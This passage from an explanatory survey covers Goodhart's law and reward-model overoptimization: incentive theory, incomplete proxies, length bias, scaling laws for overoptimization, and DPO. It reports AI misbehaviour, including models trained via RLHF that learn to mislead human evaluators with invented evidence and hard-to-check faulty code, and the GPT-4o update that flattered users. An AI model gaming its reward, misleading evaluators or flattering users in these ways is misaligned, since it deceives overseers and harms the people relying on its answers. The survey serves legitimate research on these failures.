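In the numerator, C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours the teacher takes away from higher-order thinking for each extra hour the bonus draws into basic skills. Suppose this ratio is one half, the test has no noise, and an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1. The best bonus is then 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If an hour of higher-order teaching is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5, so the school would do best to penalize high scores, even though the test measures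 basic skills perfectly. But a teacher could easily lower her pupils' scores to escape a penalty, so in practice the school should pay no bonus.

The effect reverses when C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, if pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to argue, a bonus for reading scores also encourages teachers to teach argument, and the school should offer a larger bonus than it would if the tasks were unrelated. An incomplete measure is therefore harmful only if the tasks it omits compete with the tasks it includes.

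Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a builder who renovates a home. The customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care or helpful advice, and without any care the job is worthless. The builder finds an hour of attention equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. Under a flat fee he is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the customer's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives him a reason to shift all his attention to finishing on time. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This all-or-nothing response depends on the assumption that the tasks are equally burdensome, and a real builder would probably respond more gradually.

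They wanted to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages, and cited some evidence from business. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. These patterns are consistent with the model but don't test it directly, since the firms and restaurants may differ in other ways.

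In this model the noise in the test doesn't grow with the bonus, so the score remains an equally good measure of basic skills while the teaching gets worse. Campbell's second prediction, that the indicator will distort the work it monitors, can therefore come true without his first, that the numbers will become corrupt.

### A machine with an incomplete list

A worker in this model has preferences about how to spend the day. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when the agent is instead a machine that only maximizes the objective it was given.

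"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a world with L attributes that a person cares about, where the person's utility rises with each attribute. Limited resources prevent all of the attributes from being high at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The person can list only some of the attributes and gives the machine a proxy that rises with each one listed. The machine then changes the world gradually, through feasible states only, until the proxy approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

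Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted utility as the machine optimized this proxy, and it rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. One can reproduce the shape by starting with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and letting the machine raise the first two equally while the other two fall equally:

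| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the machine helps, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the midpoint it does harm, and gaining the last 1% of the proxy lowers utility by nearly 2 points. The proxy measures revenue and engagement exactly, so this overoptimization involves no measurement error. The proxy differs from utility only in omitting diversity and well-being, so it is most misleading when those two are lowest. Kwa and colleagues suspected this kind of dependence between error and quality in Gao's experiments.

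Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute on the list. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final. The final state may still be only slightly worse than the starting one, as it is in the table.

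Unlimited losses require two further conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually reduces utility below any given level, however the machine optimizes it. If the first condition fails, the machine can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

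Diminishing returns typically satisfy the first condition. Suppose there are two attributes, x, which is on the list, and y, which is not. Their sum cannot exceed zero, and utility is (1 − e^−x) + (1 − e^−y). Both start at zero. Moving 5 units from y to x gains 0.99 on x and loses 147 on y, and further moves gain almost nothing while the losses grow exponentially. If utility were x + y, each move would gain as much on x as it lost on y, and the machine could continue indefinitely without doing harm.

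The theorem describes the limit of optimization but not how soon the harm begins, and training in practice stops well before that limit. The harm also depends on how bad the omitted attributes can get. A bad reply about a drug dose can be dangerous, while one about a film can hardly be much worse than useless. And because the model has a single resource constraint, every attribute competes with every other, which excludes helpful interactions like the one in the teaching example.

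Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies, one of which is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. This is hard to do when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a machine that could destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain must be switched off at once. But if the machine wastes no resources, the person can list the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, let the machine make a small improvement, and then revise the list. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start out yielding seven times as much per unit as diversity and well-being. All four yield the same per unit when each reaches 5, where utility peaks and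 the person should stop. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state under further assumptions. But the person must know at each step how much community well-being matters relative to revenue and how many resources it takes, even though designers left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

### A rare output with a high score

A machine need not use up any resource to arrive at a bad output, because it may simply find one that was already there. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gave a small example that illustrates the extremal variant. A policy can produce three outputs:

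| Output | Probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward. Output C has little true value but a lot of the feature, so its proxy score is slightly higher than A's. Because C is rare, the proxy still has a high correlation with true value (0.88) in an ordinary sample.

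Best-of-n returns C whenever C appears at least once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every draw is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise it returns A. The expected true value is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
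| 4 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

(The divergences are smaller than log n − (n − 1)/n because draws of the same output tie.)

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, which raises the true value. Once B has almost disappeared, further draws mostly replace A with C. The true value peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 it is lower than with no selection, while the expected proxy score keeps rising.

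The rarer C is, the larger n can get before the true value starts to fall. If C had a probability of 0.1%, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the true value would peak at n = 9 and stay above its starting level until n = 358. Someone who checked 100 ordinary outputs would have about a 90% chance of never seeing C.

Gans himself used the example for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and the expected true value falls to 0.4. But C outscores A by only 0.02, so β must be very small for this to matter, whereas best-of-n picks the highest score however small its lead. With β = 0.03, the expected true value is 0.86, slightly better than best-of-n ever achieves, and it drops below its starting level only when β is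 less than about 0.008.

The example shows that overoptimization can happen without heavy tails, and even without any randomness in the score, when a reward model gives its highest scores to rare, bad outputs. It doesn't show how often real reward models do this.

The spurious feature in this example could also illustrate the causal variant, since adding more of it to an output would raise the score but not the true value. The extremal label refers instead to where the problem appears, which is among outputs too rare to affect the original correlation.

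### Longer answers

Answer length is a more familiar example of such a feature. People who know a subject well often have more to say about it, so longer answers may be better on average, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will still reward the padding.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward from reinforcement learning came from longer outputs. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and dialogues with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). They grouped outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Better writing at a given length would raise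 the reward within bands, while merely writing more would move outputs into higher-scoring bands.

The researchers also trained policies without a reward model, basing the reward only on how close an answer came to a target length, which was longer than the policy's usual output. For comparison, they took the longest of eight ordinary outputs. They then used twelve simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, to compare both sets of outputs with those of the starting policy.

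| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain found within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, which may be partly because answers there were already close to the length limit. In all three settings, a reward based only on length did about as well with the judges as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

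These win rates are hard to interpret because the judges could also favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledged. However, training for length evidently changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with description.

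Choosing the longest of eight answers also tests the original correlation between length and quality, because it selects among answers the policy had already written. If the failure were purely causal, selecting long answers should work even though forcing answers to be longer does not. Selection worked on Stack but made little difference on WebGPT and RLCD, where the reward models' scores nonetheless had correlations of about 0.7 with length. In those two cases, length seems to have been a poor sign of quality even before anyone optimized for it.

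Attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. One adjustment to the reward cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers almost as much, so most of the extra words had raised the reward without improving the judges' opinion. But no adjustment to the training worked in all three settings, and some stopped the policy from learning. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation with length, but it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because the model had relied mostly on length.

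These figures come from small models and the open datasets of 2023. The WebGPT reward model was particularly weak, and a better one would have scored answers on more than length.

Length came to dominate even though the comparisons only slightly favoured longer answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives an example of how a small error of this kind can have a large effect. An agent can reach a valuable goal by first passing through an intermediate state. The proxy gives the goal a reward of M and mistakenly gives the intermediate state M/20. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a full cycle takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore never reaches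 the goal. Length resembles the intermediate state because an informative answer needs some length, but a policy can keep collecting the reward for length without being informative.

Length bias is also partly an extremal effect, because training moved the WebGPT and Stack policies well outside the usual range of answer lengths. Afterward, their answer lengths hardly overlapped with those of the starting policies.

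### Convincing people

People make mistakes when they judge answers, so collecting more judgments may not be enough to correct a biased reward model. A policy trained on people's approval may also learn to produce answers that encourage those mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions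 and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, a pilot study had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

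| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

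On the question-answering task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setting, so neither carelessness nor a few gullible people explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning in general.

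Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers with contradictory arguments or irrelevant invented evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case, a made-up statistic persuaded an evaluator to agree. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

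Question-answering evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training, so their approval was already a weak proxy. People with more time or expertise might be harder to mislead, and larger models might make the effect stronger or weaker. The programming result also depends on a reward that left out most of the tests, although that reward's correlation with evaluators' decisions was 0.59, close to the evaluators' agreement with each other, at 0.63.

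Strathern's wording fits this experiment better than it fits the teaching model, because here the measure became less accurate. However, correctness stayed roughly level, so the experiment does not clearly show overoptimization.

More than one of Garrabrant and Manheim's variants applies. The causal variant applies because correct answers often come with sound arguments, but making an argument more persuasive doesn't make its answer correct. The programming reward also left out most of what makes a program correct, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The outcome looks adversarial too, since a person who wanted to fool the evaluators might have written the same programs. Training alone can explain this, whether or not the policy had any aim of its own, because training made rewarded outputs more likely, and faulty outputs earned more reward when their faults were hard to find.

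### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, which took about a day.

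OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the multitask model, this corresponds to raising the bonus for one task while the incentive for another stays the same or falls.

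The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, using measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The results were favourable, as they would be if the model had learned to earn those clicks. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

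The testers' unease is weak evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Wen's experiment, that developers might be fooled along with everyone else. The testers noticed something wrong, although they could not name it precisely, and the problem was clear by the end of the first weekend. But flattery may be easier to spot than a subtle error in a program.

This evidence is much weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's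 use of ChatGPT changes over time.

If that account is right, the failure was partly one of omission, because a click records how a user felt about a single reply, not whether the advice served them well a month later. It was also causal, since agreeing with a user can earn a click without improving the advice. The adversarial label fits less well, because the users who clicked had no reason to distort the signal and most were probably giving an honest opinion of the reply.

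## The measured overoptimization curves

Five years before the GPT-4o update, researchers at OpenAI ran a cleaner test of overoptimization. They kept one proxy fixed, optimized against it by increasing amounts, from a little to a great deal, and measured the true objective each time.

### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with paid labelers judging the summaries and a penalty on KL divergence. 61% of the time, labelers preferred the summaries from a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

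To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with different penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap grew until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. One policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote long, poor summaries full of odd mannerisms, although they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

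Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to select summaries by ROUGE or by reward models. Quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by reward models.

Both measures also became less informative after training. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each measure agreed with a labeler, first for summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model before training on feedback, then for summaries from the trained policy.

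| Agreement with a labeler | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Largest reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |

ROUGE ended up no better than a coin toss. But the labelers also agreed with each other less often, so at least some of the decline probably came from harder comparisons, as one would expect once most of the summaries are fairly good. (The last figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points.)

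Measuring such curves takes a lot of human labeling. Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and each point on a curve needs further comparisons. With 600 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At that precision, a study of ten reward models with twenty points on each curve would need 120,000 comparisons, nearly twice the 64,832 in the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released.

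### A judge that never tires

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the labelers with a gold reward model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and had learned from human comparisons in an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the reply it scored higher as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of which the researchers held out for testing.

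They trained proxy reward models on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and left out two smaller models that did little better than chance. They then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. They set the scale so that the starting policy averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

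With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, because for small changes to a policy the divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that the average gold score R followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants, fitted separately for each method. In both formulas a governs the initial gains and b governs how quickly the losses catch up.

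### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd, and the peak is at

d = a/2b

where the gold score is a²/4b. The score returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance to the peak and four times the KL divergence. (A caption in the paper describes a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

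For reinforcement learning, the slope of d·log d is log d + 1, so the slope of R is a − b·log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gold score is b times that distance. The score returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance to the peak and 7.4 times the divergence. The decline after the peak is therefore much more gradual than for best-of-n.

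The paper shows the fitted constants only in graphs, so the following example uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
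| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 36 | 6 | out of reach | – | 1.02 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | – | 0.47 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which requires about 147 samples per prompt. By 22,000 samples the gold score has fallen a quarter of the way back to 0, and it would reach 0 at 24 million. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is 20 nats and the gold score is 1.08. Its gold score returns to 0 only at about 148 nats.

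Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and the invented values reproduce this difference. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. Each training step starts from the previous step's policy, so the policy can drift in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that, at the same average reward, human judges found the two methods' summaries similar in quality.

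The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed a third constant.

### A forecast before the data

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by experimenting with the data. Trying enough formulas will usually turn up one that fits, so a good fit to the same data would prove little. For best-of-n, however, they settled on the formula with results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and reported that the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately.

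This is stronger evidence than anything Goodhart or Campbell had, because the formula predicted the size of the effect as well as its direction. With the invented constants above, for example, it would have predicted a fall in the gold score from 0.95 at n = 1,000 to 0.66 at n = 60,000.

The forecast was a shorter extrapolation than the sample sizes suggest, because the formula is written in terms of d, and raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The researchers also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from low divergences to high ones, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula, so this was not a true advance prediction.

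They could forecast the gold score better than the proxy score, which the policy was optimizing. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d at high divergences, but a straight line did not fit well, and extrapolations from low divergences came out too low.

### Bigger reward models, bigger policies

With the policy and the training data held fixed, the gold score peaked higher and later with larger reward models. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every size, and only b fell as the reward model grew. These trends let them predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes.

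A small change in b can shift the peak substantially under the reinforcement-learning formula, because the peak depends on b through an exponential. In the worked example, reducing b from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.08 to 1.48.

Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that any two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this.

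Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected a larger policy to find a proxy's faults sooner, but it did not. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model of 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with better replies and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A second comparison, with a reward model of 3 billion parameters, gave similar results, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

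### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalized policy settled at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score that an unpenalized policy had at that divergence. Stopping the unpenalized run there would have had the same effect.

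The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so someone watching only the proxy would have been more misled.

The researchers warned that the result may depend on the training settings. The algorithm they used, proximal policy optimization, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

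This is a more ordinary failure than the one Kwa and colleagues described. The penalty kept the policy close to its starting point but did not steer it towards better replies.

### Fresh labels along the way

Instead of stopping, engineers can collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's replies, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a and b are the same in every round and the distances simply add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

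R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Relabelling therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score and doesn't change the part of the formula that depends on a. In the worked example, a single round to the peak at d = 4.5 gives a gold score of 1.08. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 1.49, for a total of 2.57.

The estimate becomes implausible when the number of rounds is large. With k rounds, the new formula peaks at k times the original distance and k times the original gold score, so a hundred rounds could achieve a hundred times the improvement. Even at a fixed total distance, adding rounds would keep raising the score indefinitely. This happens because each round becomes very short, and the formula's slope is far too steep over very short distances. Gao and colleagues accepted that their result could hold only up to some number of rounds. They did not test it, so the formula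 is best read as a reason to expect some benefit from relabelling.

### What a and b might mean

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two constants to Garrabrant and Manheim's variants. If a proxy's only fault were independent normal error, the gold score would, by the regressional formula, rise in fixed proportion to the proxy score. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, so the gold score would then follow a shallower straight line. The researchers therefore interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the regressional effect.

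They attributed b mostly to the extremal variant, because the policy's replies become less like those in the reward model's training data as optimization continues. On this view, b is smaller for larger reward models because they score unfamiliar replies more accurately.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but no experiment in the paper tests it. A test could add noise to the proxy while keeping the replies familiar, or make the replies less familiar without adding noise, and check which constant changes. One can't identify the cause from the shape of the curve alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that independent error with a power-law tail can also make the true objective rise and fall, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell obtained the same shape from a proxy with no error in what it measured. Gao and colleagues expected the causal variant to look much like the regressional one in their data.

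In the reinforcement-learning formula, the value of a depends on the unit of divergence. If one measured KL divergence in bits instead of nats, the curve in the worked example would be the same, but the ratio of a to b would change from 2.5 to about 2.7. So one can't treat a by itself as the amount of noise in a proxy.

### The gold model's own mistakes

One of the paper's examples shows how the top-ranked reply to "What is full of holes but still holds water?" changes as n increases. The best of 10 replies, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, 0.90, but a gold score of −0.34. The change from 10 to 100 replies looks like plain overoptimization, but the best of 30,000, a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

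The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and individual questions can behave erratically. The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is treating the gold model's mistakes as truth. When a policy learns to write replies that the gold model scores too highly, the experiment records an improvement. The method can detect a mismatch between the proxy and its labels, but not one between the labels and what people want. It would therefore miss the effect Wen and colleagues found, in which people approved of convincing wrong answers.

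The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture and similar training, so they may have shared some errors. If so, the proxies would seem more reliable than they would with human judges. Gao and colleagues listed this as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. They fitted the formulas in only one environment, although they had seen visually similar curves in another, WebGPT, where a model answers questions using web searches.

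"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says its experiments probably do not capture the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It warns that the formulas might break down for models that can.

The experiment with human labelers showed the same rise and fall without a gold model, so the overall shape is not just a by-product of the synthetic judge. It doesn't test the exact formulas, because Stiennon and colleagues didn't fit any.

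### Training without a separate reward model

A natural explanation for these curves is that training keeps sending the reward model new replies, and eventually finds some that it scores too highly. A newer family of methods removes that step. Their starting point is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β, which, as in Gans's example, multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

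r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

where π₀ is the starting policy. The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from another. Engineers can therefore put this expression into the formula that predicts which of two replies a person will prefer, and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices well. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs neither a separate reward model nor any new replies during training.

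In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct alignment algorithms still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

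For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. This happened within a single pass through the data, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't be the cause. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO.

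Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between A and B, with each winning once. The best prediction is that A and B are equally good, so any policy that treats them equally fits the data perfectly. One such policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each, but another gives nearly all of its probability to C, which nobody has judged.

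Real data leave far more freedom because they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible replies. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the data. The extremal variant can therefore appear even when nobody searches for high-scoring replies.

Length again contributed to the overoptimization. Implicit reward correlated more strongly with response length in small models than in large ones. But correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so other errors must also have contributed.

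The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-n formula, did about as well. The experiment therefore supports a win rate that rises and then falls as a function of √KL, but it doesn't favour either formula. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so similar curves are hard to tell apart. The win rates also depend on GPT-4's judgments, which are only a proxy for people's.

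*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposed a different formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Of the several candidate formulas it compared, it found that a square-root-logarithmic form fits well across model sizes, optimization methods and amounts of noise in the preferences. The broad pattern therefore seems easier to reproduce than any particular equation for it.

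### Judges that write out their verdicts

The reward models discussed so far produce a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two replies and writes down which one is better, sometimes after reasoning at length. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used short stories to test whether a judge that reasons is a better guide for training.

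They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On pairs it had not seen, the gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned to give a verdict immediately by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold judge's verdict.

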